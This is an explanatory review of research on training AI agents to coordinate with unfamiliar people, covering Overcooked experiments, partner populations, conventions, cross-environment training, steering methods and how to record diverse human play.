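# Representing the diversity of human behaviour in training data for coordination

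## Training an agent for people it has never met

Human-AI coordination is the problem of building an artificial agent that can carry out a joint task with a person. Intended uses include household robots, assistants for elderly or disabled people, and self-driving cars that share the road with other drivers. In most of these uses, the agent meets people who took no part in its training. They have their own habits about who does what and in what order, and the agent has to fit in with them from the start.

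Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they play a very large number of practice games and the training algorithm makes actions that led to good scores more probable. Each game needs a second player, and people cannot play enough of them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained each agent for at least 100 million time steps, or 250,000 games of 400 steps. The best-known collection of human games for the same task holds 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about three times as long. Agents therefore train with recorded or simulated partners instead of people. They learn about human behaviour only from those partners, so they get no practice with habits that none of the partners have.

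### A game with one shared score

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multiplayer games by how the players' rewards relate. Players may compete, have partly conflicting interests, or all receive the same reward. Work on coordination with people mostly uses games with a common reward, so the players have no conflict of interest and the only difficulty is acting together.

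At every time step such a game is in some state, for example the positions of two cooks and the contents of their pots. Both players choose an action, the game moves to a new state, and both receive the same reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation can include what happened earlier in the game, so a policy can respond to a partner's past behaviour while the rule itself stays fixed. Write π for the policy of the *cooperator*, the agent in training, and μ for the policy of its *partner*. The expected score of the pair is

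$$V(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and 𝔼 is the average over all randomness in the game, including the players' choices. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early points count for more than late ones during training. Liang and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a soup delivered 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much. Published scores are normally point totals without the discount. Some papers write J or S instead of V.

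### Overcooked

Most of the experiments use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, fill a dish and take it to the serving counter. Each soup they serve earns the team 20 points. A cook has six actions: moving in any of four directions, standing still, and "interact", which does whatever the square in front allows, such as putting an onion on a counter. A game lasts 400 time steps.

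The kitchens, or layouts, differ in what the pair has to sort out.

| Layout | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Both cooks work in one small space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fill the pots, the other to deliver soups |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks have to travel between opposite corners of a ring |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
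| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the counter beats carrying them around it, which is not obvious at first |
| Multi-Strategy Counter | The cooks also have to agree on onion soup or tomato soup |

The first five come from Carroll and colleagues. Liang and colleagues added Multi-Strategy Counter, a variant of Counter Circuit in which a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish, so a cook has to work out what the other is making.

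Over 700 papers have used the game to study coordination with new partners, according to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Almost all of them train and test agents in the same kitchen, so only the partner is new. Scores from different papers are seldom directly comparable, because some researchers let people play for 200 steps, while others use games of 540 steps and count deliveries instead of points.

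### Conventions, and partners who do not share them

Much of the trouble between an agent and a stranger comes from *conventions*. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can circulate clockwise or counterclockwise. Either direction works if both cooks keep to it, but they block each other if they go in opposite directions. Some authors use the word more strictly, for pairs of policies in which neither player could raise the score by changing alone.

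*Self-play* means that a policy plays with a copy of itself, usually as a way of training it, and the word also stands for the score it then reaches. The copy changes whenever the policy does, so the two settle on some convention and become very good at it. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of an agent whose partner has always brought the onions from the right. A person who brings them from the left creates a situation that never came up in training, and the agent may not react sensibly. (Experiments with human players bear this out.)

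*Cross-play* pairs two policies from separate training runs, and the term again refers to the score as well. Suppose one run produces a cook that fills only the top pot, and another produces a cook that collects soup only from the bottom pot. Each does well with the partner from its own run, but together they deliver nothing. Because the two positions in a game often differ, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) average the cross-play score over both ways of assigning the roles in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.

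The *best response* to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define it in *ZSC-Eval* by a formula that, in the notation above, reads

$$BR(\mu)=\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi,\mu)$$

The best response to a particular person can differ a good deal from the best plan for two perfect players. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in Asymmetric Advantages when one soup is ready and another pot still lacks an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to add the onion while the agent, which is closer to the serving counter, delivers the soup. But the person seems to be going for a plate, so the agent should add the onion instead. If it follows the fastest plan anyway, it fetches a second plate that nobody needs.

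*Behaviour cloning* creates a partner from recorded games by training a policy to predict the action that a person took in each recorded situation. If people holding an onion in front of a half-full pot dropped it in nine times out of ten, the clone should do so with a probability of about 0.9. A clone that replaces people in training or testing is called a *human proxy*. Carroll and colleagues split their recordings into two halves and trained a clone on each, so that they could train an agent with one clone and test it with the other.

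*Zero-shot coordination* means working with a new partner without having practised together, as when two cooks who have never met start a game in Cramped Room. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines it more narrowly. Several designers build agents separately, and the agents then meet once. The designers may agree beforehand on a general training method but not on strategies. This agreement doesn't extend to human partners, who haven't agreed to any training method. "Zero-shot" rules out practice and retraining, but a policy may still respond to what its partner does during the game. *Ad hoc teamwork* is an older, broader term for working with unknown teammates. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) classes zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all teammates receive identical rewards.

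### The two-stage procedure

Designers usually train a cooperator in two stages. They first build a *partner population*, the set of policies the cooperator will practise with, and freeze it so that the policies stop learning. They then train the cooperator by reinforcement learning, drawing a partner from the population for each game.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe a simple method in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points and saved three copies of each, before training, at half its final score, and at the end. Separate runs can settle on different conventions, and the early copies represent unskilled players. They then trained a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn uniformly from this pool, which no longer learned. The set-up has changed little since. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination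 via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), the agent plays each game with one of 16 self-play partners, all equally likely to be chosen, and is tested with a separate population trained by the same procedure.

Freezing the partners matters because if they kept learning, they would adjust to the cooperator, and it would have less need to adjust to them. Strouse and colleagues point out that when a population learns together for a common reward, its members tend to converge on the same way of playing, which removes the variety that having many partners was meant to provide.

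With n partners μ₁ to μₙ, the cooperator's objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi),\qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,V(\pi,\mu_i)$$

where p_i is the share of training games that goes to partner i. In words: take the score that the cooperator can expect with each partner, multiply it by how often that partner turns up, and add the results; then look for the policy with the largest total. If every partner is equally likely, p_i is 1/n and J is a plain average.

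Zhang and colleagues call this *population-based training*. Carroll and colleagues used the same name for an older evolutionary method, in which agents train with one another and altered copies of the best agents replace the worst. The term can therefore confuse readers of both papers.

The designers care about average performance with people, but J measures average performance with stand-ins. Wang and colleagues define separate sets of training partners and deployment partners, and the designer has to choose training partners that produce a cooperator that does well with the deployment partners. The training algorithm has no access to the people, so if the training population contains only clockwise cooks, a cooperator can fail with every counterclockwise person without lowering J.

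### The meeting game

A simple example is the meeting game, in which two players each choose one of three places, A, B or C, in each of ten rounds. They choose at the same time and cannot talk, but they see each other's choice after each round. They score one point for every round in which they choose the same place, for a maximum of 10. Each person in this example chooses the same place every round, with 70% choosing A, 25% choosing B and 5% choosing C.

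The game and its shares are invented, but similar games are well known. Thomas Schelling asked where two people who have lost each other in New York should go to meet. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score a point only if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, they can expect 0.1 points. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, two sensible strangers will both pull it because it is the only one that stands out. A self-play agent learns to pull one of the other levers, because its copy always pulls the same lever and a match there scores 1 point.

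Self-play in the meeting game can settle on any of the three places, because all three give the same reward. If the agent learns to go to A in every round, it scores 10 with its copy. When it plays with a person who goes to B, it scores nothing in the first round and then has to respond to a partner who has just gone to B. This never happened in training, so no reward has shaped what the agent does next. If it keeps going to A, it finishes the game with 0.

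| Policy | With its own copy | With an A person | With a B person | With a C person | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Always B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Always C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| A first, then wherever the partner last went | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.7 |

The last column shows J calculated with people instead of simulated partners. For the policy that follows its partner, this is 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.05 × 9 = 9.7. All four policies score 10 in self-play, so training by self-play does not favour the one that suits nearly everybody.

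Real people are less rigid than this. Carroll and colleagues saw participants work out an agent's habits and get out of its way, which raises the team's score without the agent playing any better. A designer also has no list of places and percentages for real people. To train a cooking partner, the designer has to find out how people differ, record those differences, and choose a measure of diversity that shows whether a set of partners covers them. The partners can come from training objectives that make them behave differently, from knowledge about people, or from recorded play. Some strategies will still be missing, most likely the kitchen's equivalents of place C, and the designer has to find them. The designer also has to decide how often the cooperator should practise with each partner, and finally test it with people whose play was not used in any of these steps.

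## Why training data must cover the ways people behave

Building a varied set of partners takes far more work than self-play. The usual justification starts from the fact that many tasks allow several good ways of working together that fail when mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared what agents from separate self-play runs do in Coordination Ring when a cook stands in the bottom left corner with an onion. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise trip, and others preferred to go right, which starts a counterclockwise one.

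People do not all follow the same convention. Carroll and colleagues saw no fixed preference for one direction among people in the ring, and people used both pots in Asymmetric Advantages. If everyone went clockwise, a designer could train with only clockwise partners.

No reward has shaped what a policy does in situations that never came up in training. The policy is usually a neural network, which still gives action probabilities in those situations. These may be sensible, but there is less reason to expect this the less a situation resembles anything in training.

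So a partner with an unfamiliar convention soon takes the game into situations the cooperator has not practised. The cooperator may then act badly, which leads to even less familiar situations, with hundreds of steps still to play. To prevent this, the training data needs *coverage*, which means that for each way people behave, it should include a partner that calls for a similar response, even if that partner doesn't behave exactly like any real person.

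Competitive games are more forgiving when an agent misjudges how others will play, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with two small examples. In the competitive example, the agent chooses a move that should earn 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses a move that earns 8 points if its partner does the right thing, but the partner does something else and both get 1. This may be why self-play worked so well in Go, even though the agents had not played people in training.

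### The 2019 Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in their five kitchens. They trained some agents by self-play, some by the older evolutionary method, with three agents learning together, and some with a behaviour-cloned partner. All of them then played 400-step games with a separate clone that served as the human proxy. For comparison, they also trained an agent with the proxy itself, to see how well an agent could do with that partner.

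The self-play and evolutionary agents scored very well with partners of their own kind and much worse with the proxy. They struggled even to match a plain clone in the cooperator's role. The agents trained with a clone did better than both. Part of the drop arises because the proxy cooks more slowly than a self-play agent. However, the comparison agent had the same slow partner and still scored far more than the self-play agents, so the proxy's slowness cannot explain the whole drop.

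The researchers then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents that had trained with a clone scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two types in the remaining kitchens. Over all kitchens, their advantage was statistically significant against agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and by the evolutionary method (p < 0.01).

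These results exclude 41 games, many played by people who mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what would break it. When those games are included, the advantage over self-play narrowly misses significance (p = 0.06).

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually expected movement in only one direction for any given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the two collided repeatedly until the person gave way. The agents trained with a clone were more flexible. They kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying an onion. These are Carroll and colleagues' impressions from watching games; they did not count collisions.

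The experiment compared one human-like partner with partners that were not human-like, so it did not test variety directly. It does suggest that having several partners is not enough, because the evolutionary agents trained with several and still had the same problem. Carroll and colleagues also considered that a clone, which acts more randomly than a self-play agent, may help by taking its partner into more situations rather than by resembling a person. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

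They suggested using several models of people in later training populations. These models could be inaccurate as long as "in aggregate they cover the range of possible human behavior".

### Three training sets in the meeting game

Suppose the people in the meeting game are 70% A people, 25% B people and 5% C people, and a designer trains three agents, each with a different selection of these people.

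| Training partners | What the agent learns | With an A person | With a B person | With a C person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always go to A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| A and B | Start at A; if the partner was not at A, go to B | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9.25 |
| A, B and C | Start at A, then go wherever the partner last went | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.70 |

The average for the middle row is 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.25. With a C person, this agent goes to A in the first round and misses them. It then goes to B for the other nine rounds, because in training every partner who was not at A was at B. No agent can average more than 9.70, because it can't know where a stranger will go in the first round and A is the best guess.

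The middle agent could have learned a better rule. When it trains with only A and B people, "go to B" and "follow the partner" earn exactly the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. If the agent happens to learn to follow its partner, it scores 9.70 without ever having met a C person. A gap in the training data therefore removes the practice games in which the bad rule would have lost points, but it doesn't guarantee failure.

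Adding B people raises the average by 2.25 points, and adding C people raises it by only another 0.45. A designer who looks only at the average might leave C people out, even though adding them raises the score from 0 to 9 for someone who goes to C.

### How close a training partner has to be

It is possible to prove that a sufficiently similar training partner protects the cooperator's score. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) do so in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, where they also build a partner population with a bonus for varied actions. Write μ_H for a person's policy and μ_i for that of a training partner. The two are ε-close if, for every action a in every situation s,

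$$\left|\frac{\mu_H(a\mid s)}{\mu_i(a\mid s)}-1\right|<\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, for example, if the training partner puts an onion in the pot with a probability of 0.50, the person must do so with a probability between 0.495 and 0.505. Let T be the number of steps in the game and C the cooperator's lowest score with any training partner. Then

$$V(\pi,\mu_H)>(1-\varepsilon)^{T}\,V(\pi,\mu_i)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)^{T}\,C$$

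The probability of any complete sequence of moves in a game is a product that includes one factor for each of the partner's choices. Replacing the training partner with the person reduces each of these factors by at most 1%, so over 200 steps the sequence keeps at least 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its original probability. Since this holds for every possible game, and Overcooked has no negative points, the expected score also keeps at least 13% of its value.

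That is a weak guarantee for two players who are nearly identical. If a person has an independent 1% chance of choosing differently from the training partner at each step, the two will differ at least once in 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, of 200-step games. The formula in effect counts all of those games as scoring nothing, although one different step usually lowers the score very little. In a 400-step game, the guaranteed share falls to about 1.8%, and ε would have to be below 0.0017 to guarantee half the score.

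The definition also fails when one player sometimes does something that the other never does. For example, a person in the meeting game might go to A in 99% of rounds and to B in the rest. An agent that always goes to A would average 9.9 points with this person, a loss of only 0.1 points. Yet no ε makes the person close to a training partner who always chooses A, because the ratio for B has a zero denominator, so the formula doesn't cover this case.

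Small differences can sometimes be as costly as the formula allows. In two kitchens, Carroll and colleagues tried a planner that worked out its moves from an exact model of its partner. It did well when the model was right. When it planned with one clone and played with the other, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. (All the players in this test acted without any randomness, which made loops more likely.)

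The theorem supports the coverage argument in principle but gives little help in deciding how many partners to train with. Zhao and colleagues expect that a more diverse population is more likely to include someone close to a given person. This is plausible but does not follow from the theorem. The theorem also compares partners' actions, whereas coverage concerns the responses a partner needs. A cook who pauses before picking up each onion may be far from every training partner by the theorem's definition and still need the same help.

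### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

Carroll and colleagues also suggested that self-play might work if one agent had to learn many different kitchens. The agent could no longer rely on habits that suit only one layout, and the more general habits it learned might also work with people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their method, CEC, trains a single agent by self-play and changes the environment from game to game.

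The first CEC experiment used a small grid game in which two players have to reach two different green squares. In the fixed version, one player can go up and the other down, or the reverse, and both plans are equally good. Ordinary self-play agents often failed in this version when paired with agents from other training runs. CEC agents trained with randomly placed players and goals and never saw the fixed version, but when paired this way they scored 0.931 in it, on a scale where perfect responses would earn 0.955.

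In a harder version, the players could meet the goal at either of two pairs of squares, which raised the number of good plans from two to four. CEC's score fell to 0.404, which was still better than the 0.251 scored by agents that had trained with a partner population on that same layout. The extra plans may not be the only reason for the drop, since the task is also harder to learn, but training on varied layouts clearly had not solved the problem of choosing between conventions.

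For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and trained each agent for 3 billion steps. They compared CEC with two methods that train in one kitchen at a time. The first was fictitious co-play, the two-stage method of Strouse and colleagues. The second was E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions. In 100 new kitchens, agents from both methods scored zero, while CEC agents could cook. CEC agents also averaged higher scores in the five original kitchens, where they had never trained, when agents were paired with others from different runs of the same method.

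Eighty people then played 200-step games in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CEC scored significantly more than fictitious co-play (p < 0.001) but less than E3T. It had the fewest collisions of all the agents, and people rated it as the most adaptive and least frustrating. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general habit of keeping out of the way, which may lower its score.

This is good evidence that a designer can get some of the benefit of varied partners from varied kitchens, but it doesn't show that adding partners would be pointless. When Jha and colleagues added them by running E3T across generated kitchens, the combination scored 28.21 points in the original kitchens, against 130.51 for CEC alone. They blamed the extra noise in training and thought a larger network and more time might help.

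Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains several self-play agents, each across many generated environments. As in fictitious co-play, a cooperator then trains with copies of these agents saved early, midway and late in their training, also across many environments. The cooperator must also predict the next state of the game, which it cannot do well without anticipating its partner's actions.

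Their foraging task is close to a meeting game with two places. Both players must reach the same one of two goals on a grid and stay there, and the goals move between games. CEC coped well with new goal positions but did worse with a new partner. With both a new partner and new positions, it scored about half as much as CECP. Moving the goals rules out a habit such as "go to the top right corner", but many other habits still work. One run could learn to meet at the goal further left and another at the goal further right, and both would score perfectly in self-play.

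In the Overcooked study, 73 people each played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit layout. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, which included CEC and fictitious co-play, and people found it more adaptive and less frustrating. Zhang and colleagues could tell from CECP's internal activity whether its partner was a copy from early, middle or late in training, but could not tell this from CEC's. In one situation in Coordination Ring, CECP put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but with a less trained partner it tended to walk to a pot that needed just one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

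The comparison has two weaknesses. First, CECP differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction task, and removing the prediction task clearly reduced performance with agents from other runs. The human study did not separate these two differences, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the partners. Second, the study left out E3T, the method that had outscored CEC with people. Still, the foraging result is evidence against the idea that varied environments make varied partners unnecessary.

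### Steering partners instead of adapting to them

The coverage argument so far has assumed that people never adapt. Suppose instead that B and C people in the meeting game give up after two missed rounds and go wherever the agent last went. An agent that always goes to A now scores 8 with them instead of 0, and its average rises from 7.0 to 9.4. The agent that follows its partner still averages 9.7, so the benefit of full coverage shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.3. Carroll and colleagues suspect that a similar effect made their results weaker with people than with the proxy, which could not adapt.

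If people adjust anyway, an agent might do better by leading them towards a way of playing that works well, as Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity*. They point out that no set of simulated partners can include everything people do, especially in larger teams. They also worry that an agent trained with ever more partners will play tolerably with everyone but fail to keep up any really effective routine.

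Their method, influence-based team steering, starts with a pool of five teams. During the teams' training, an agent earns a bonus for actions that help a teammate do something useful soon afterwards. For agent i in a team of n, the bonus is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max\left(q_{i\to j}-\omega_j,\;0\right)$$

Both q and ω are predicted probabilities that teammate j will take a key action within the next four steps. A key action is the one expected to change the positions of cooks and objects the most. Only q takes into account what agent i has just done. If agent i puts an onion on the counter and this raises the predicted probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the difference between q and ω is 0.3.

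A second network looks at the last 20 steps of a game and estimates how much the play resembles each team in the pool. Call this estimate p_t(m) for team m, and let S(m) be that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The cooperator then trains with partners from the pool and earns a second bonus whenever play becomes more like that of the better teams over the next ten steps:

$$Q_t=\sum_{m=1}^{5}p_t(m)\,S(m),\qquad r_t^{\text{steer}}=\max\left(Q_{t+10}-Q_t,\;0\right)$$

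Suppose play resembles a team of quality 1.0 and a team of quality 0.4 equally, so Q is 0.70. If the estimate shifts to 80% for the better team ten steps later, Q rises to 0.88 and the bonus is the increase, 0.18. The training algorithm adds half of this bonus to the ordinary reward.

The method helped most in Pipeline, a kitchen where ingredients need a long series of actions before anyone scores. With simulated partners in the two-player version, the method scored 231.7, against 198.8 for Zhao and colleagues' method. In Asymmetric Advantages, where scoring is easy, plain self-play scored slightly higher than the method, 800.9 against 775.7.

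Sheng and Paleja also ran a study with 30 people to compare steering against Zhao and colleagues' method and Liang and colleagues' generative partners. Ten people each played with just an agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each had an agent as a third cook.

| Setting with a significant difference | Steering | Zhao and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person and one agent | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
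| Forced Coordination, two people and one agent | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The study made 12 comparisons across three kitchens, two team sizes and two rival methods, and four were statistically significant. Each condition had only ten people or pairs, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences in either direction.

These results support giving agents some help in finding effective routines, particularly where rewards are rare. They are weaker evidence against the need for coverage, because the method still depends on it. Sheng and Paleja give their teams a bonus for behaving differently from each other, much as Zhao and colleagues do, and none of their tests with people used a version without this bonus. Steering also cannot help with someone who will not change their behaviour. If a person goes to C in every round, an agent that waits at A for ten rounds scores 0.

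The pool also limits which ways of cooperating the agent can lead people towards, and Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that it may lack the ones people would prefer. The network that compares play with the five teams has no "none of these" option, so its five estimates always add up to 1, even for a person who plays like none of the teams.

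## How people differ when they coordinate, and how to record it

How well a dataset covers human behaviour depends on what each person needs from a partner, so before collecting recordings, a designer has to ask which differences between people would change the partner's best response.

### Differences that matter to a partner

People differ most clearly in the conventions they form. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, paired strangers online and showed them twelve tangrams, abstract figures built from simple geometric shapes. One player described a figure so that the other could click on it. Each figure came up six times, and the descriptions became shorter and settled into labels that differed widely between pairs. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that people do not carry such labels over to a new partner.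 An agent that has learned one pair's labels would have to learn new ones with the next person.

People also prefer different roles. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which two players drag objects into a goal area under realistic physics. One player can move a small object, but a large one takes both. Kang and colleagues expect some people to wait for help with the large objects, some to work on small ones alone, and some to do very little. A good partner has to notice which of these a person is doing. When 32 people played with trained agents, participants said that one agent trained by imitation often failed to help. In one example, it went to pick up small objects while the person slowly dragged another object alone.

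Some people lead and others follow. In the tangram game, a quarter of the matchers sent no message at all during the first twelve descriptions, while others asked questions or proposed their own labels. This difference can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a person in the meeting game starts at B and then goes wherever the agent last went. The agent that starts at A and then follows its partner did best with people who never move, but with this person it swaps places every round and scores 0. An agent that always goes to A scores 9.

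Play also changes as people learn. In Cramped Room, participants in Carroll and colleagues' study could learn to keep clear of the one route that self-play agents used to deliver soup. Someone who improves in this way may be learning about the game or about the partner. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) shows how to tell the two apart. In that study, 151 pairs played a similar tangram game, in which some figures came up repeatedly and others served as controls. Players became faster overall, but the gain was larger for the repeated figures, which suggests that they had learned something specific as a pair. An agent probably does better to keep its habits steady while its partner is still learning, because a person cannot learn a habit that keeps changing.

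The evidence on skill comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about what to play or discard. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents with human experts as partners for strangers. The experts, who had all played for more than 500 hours, did clearly better than the agents when paired with other experts, but the agents tended to do better with non-experts. The best partner may therefore depend on the person's skill, though each group played few games, so the estimates are very uncertain.

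A person's speed matters in some situations and not in others. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner designed for a partner who plays perfectly, and much of its loss with the human proxy seemed to come from planning for faster movement than people manage. An agent that needs a person to clear a corridor in time must plan differently for a slow walker, but it may not need to if the two work at opposite ends of the kitchen. Reaction time can also carry information. The Hanabi researchers made their agents pause longer before uncertain moves, partly so that players would not recognise them by their pace.

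People's errors can also change the best response to them. In the tangram game, matchers picked the wrong figure in more than a fifth of the first twelve trials, and how much a director later shortened a description depended on whether the matcher had got it right. Suppose an A person in the meeting game goes to B by mistake in 10% of rounds. An agent that always goes to A scores 9.0 on average with this person. The agent that follows its partner scores only 0.9 + 9 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 8.28, because it goes to B after every slip. It would do better to wait for a second miss before moving, but an agent has no reason to learn this from partners who never slip.

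### What existing recordings contain

Carroll and colleagues recorded only 76 joint games of Overcooked, all played by paid online workers. Each game has two players, so the 17 games in the Asymmetric Advantages layout involve at most 34 people, and the 12 in the Forced Coordination layout at most 24. Each clone learns from only about half the games, so the Forced Coordination clone imitates at most a dozen people. A way of playing that one person in twenty uses could easily be missing from its data.

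Carroll and colleagues also removed games that scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone, such as 220 points in Cramped Room. This removes careless players, but it also removes pairs in which one person stood still or kept getting in the way, and a household robot will meet people like that.

Far more games of Hanabi are available. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They released 3,079 of them and used the whole collection to build human proxies for testing other researchers' agents. All the players follow the H-Group conventions, a collection of strategies and techniques. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the games are still varied, because the way players combine these techniques varies from person to person and with skill.

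The scores suggest a narrow range of skill despite the number of games. The released two-player games average 23.4 out of 25 points. Three mistakes end a game with a score of 0, but the lowest score in the release is 13, so it includes no games that failed this way. The games show in detail how practised players cooperate when they share a set of conventions, but not how two beginners manage without one.

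*Moving Out* compares recordings of ordinary players with those of four experts and of agents trained with reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues recruited 36 college students in 18 pairs as the ordinary players and kept about 1,000 recordings from 12 maps. The average distance between the paths in two recordings was 7.01 for the students, 4.64 for the experts and 4.36 for the agents, and three other measures of diversity gave the same order.

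This is some evidence that experts and trained agents are poor substitutes for a broad group of people. However, the student group was nine times the size of the expert group, so the comparison does not separate the effect of expertise from that of group size. The measures also depend only on where the players went, so clumsy steering counts as variety even if the partner does not need to act differently in response.

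Kang and colleagues then divided the students into two groups, trained separate agents on each, and paired the agents with each other. One agent that imitates people completed 32% of the task with a partner trained on the same group and 26% with a partner trained on the other. Some of this drop probably comes from pairing agents from separate training runs rather than from differences in how the two groups played, because agents trained without any human recordings also scored lower in the same kind of test, falling from 19% to 16%.

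Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, recorded decisions instead of movements. Two students played a match of three rounds. Every round, each player first chose whether to spend 15 points to raise the pair's "team skill" for the rest of the match. Each then chose between a team task and an individual task. The individual task always earned a player 73 points. If both chose the team task, each earned points equal to the current team skill, which started at 87. A player who chose it alone earned 17. Because each player invested their own points, their interests differed slightly, unlike those of two cooks in Overcooked.

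The 606 students each played eight paid matches with randomly chosen partners, for a total of 2,424 matches. Every match consists of 12 yes-or-no decisions, so Gill and colleagues counted how many decisions differed between any two matches and used an algorithm to group similar matches. This produced seven groups and left 15.2% of matches unclassified. In five groups, nearly everyone chose the team task, but the pairs differed in how much they invested and when they stopped. In the other two, one or both players often chose the individual task.

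These are groups of matches, not types of people. The value of an investment varied between matches, from 2 to 20 points of team skill. Among the five groups that kept to the team task, those that invested more were in matches where an investment was worth more on average. The same student could therefore appear in one group when an investment was worth a lot and in another when it was worth little. The algorithm also required each group to contain at least 3% of the matches, about 73, so it would treat a rarer pattern as noise or merge it into a larger group.

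### Recruiting and pairing people

None of these experiments recorded everything a designer would want, but their methods combine well. The first step is to recruit the people the agent will serve, including beginners and people who rarely play games. Experts are useful too, but they should be only part of the group, even though they learn the controls quickly and finish more games.

Each person should play with several partners. If a pair always meets at B, the recordings cannot show whether both prefer B or one of them gave in. A person who meets three different partners at B probably prefers it, or at least tends to lead. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020) describes an experiment with this design, in which 92 online workers each played a naming game with three partners in turn. Each partner had a coloured avatar, so the workers knew whom they were playing with.

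The order of partners also matters. The model in *From partners to populations* (2021) predicts that people partly return to their original expectations when they get a new partner, but carry over more from earlier partners as they meet more people. A person may therefore behave differently with their third partner than with their first. If partners change too quickly, pairs have no time to adapt. This was the case in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), where players named the same picture throughout and got a new random partner after every round, although that design suits the study of how a convention spreads through a group.

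Participants should also swap roles. In Moving Out, each pair played a map three times, swapped characters, and played it three more times. The same swap in Asymmetric Advantages would show whether a person delivers soups by preference or because they started on the side where delivering is easier.

The pairs in Moving Out practised for ten minutes before the recording began. This saves time explaining the controls, but the recordings miss how two people behave when they first play together, which is the situation an agent faces with a stranger. It would be better to let people practise alone and to record their first joint game.

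Six to eight games per person, about what Kang and colleagues and Gill and colleagues used in each setting, are enough to see some change with practice. Whether to collect more games per person or recruit more people depends on what the data lack. Dizdarević and colleagues trained one agent with a clone of players from the 1,858 released two-player games and another with a clone trained on all 101,096. The first scored 19.41 with the human proxies, and the second scored 22.59. More games clearly helped the agent play with one community, but the proxies came from that same community, so the result does not show that more games would help it play with anyone else. To cover other ways of playing, the designer needs other people. The number of people needed to observe a rare strategy has to be calculated separately.

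### What to keep with each game

A recording of the moves alone is hard to use later. The following details are easy to save at the time and often impossible to recover afterwards.

| Detail | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| A code for each person that stays the same in every game | To compare one person's play with different partners |
| Partner, role and position in the order of games | To separate preferences from the effects of role and practice |
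| Time of every action | To measure reaction times and pauses |
| Previous experience and a score from playing alone | To measure skill without the partner's influence |
| Rejected games and the reason for each rejection | To put weak or passive players back in if the agent has to serve them |
| Moves made by software | To avoid treating them as human behaviour |

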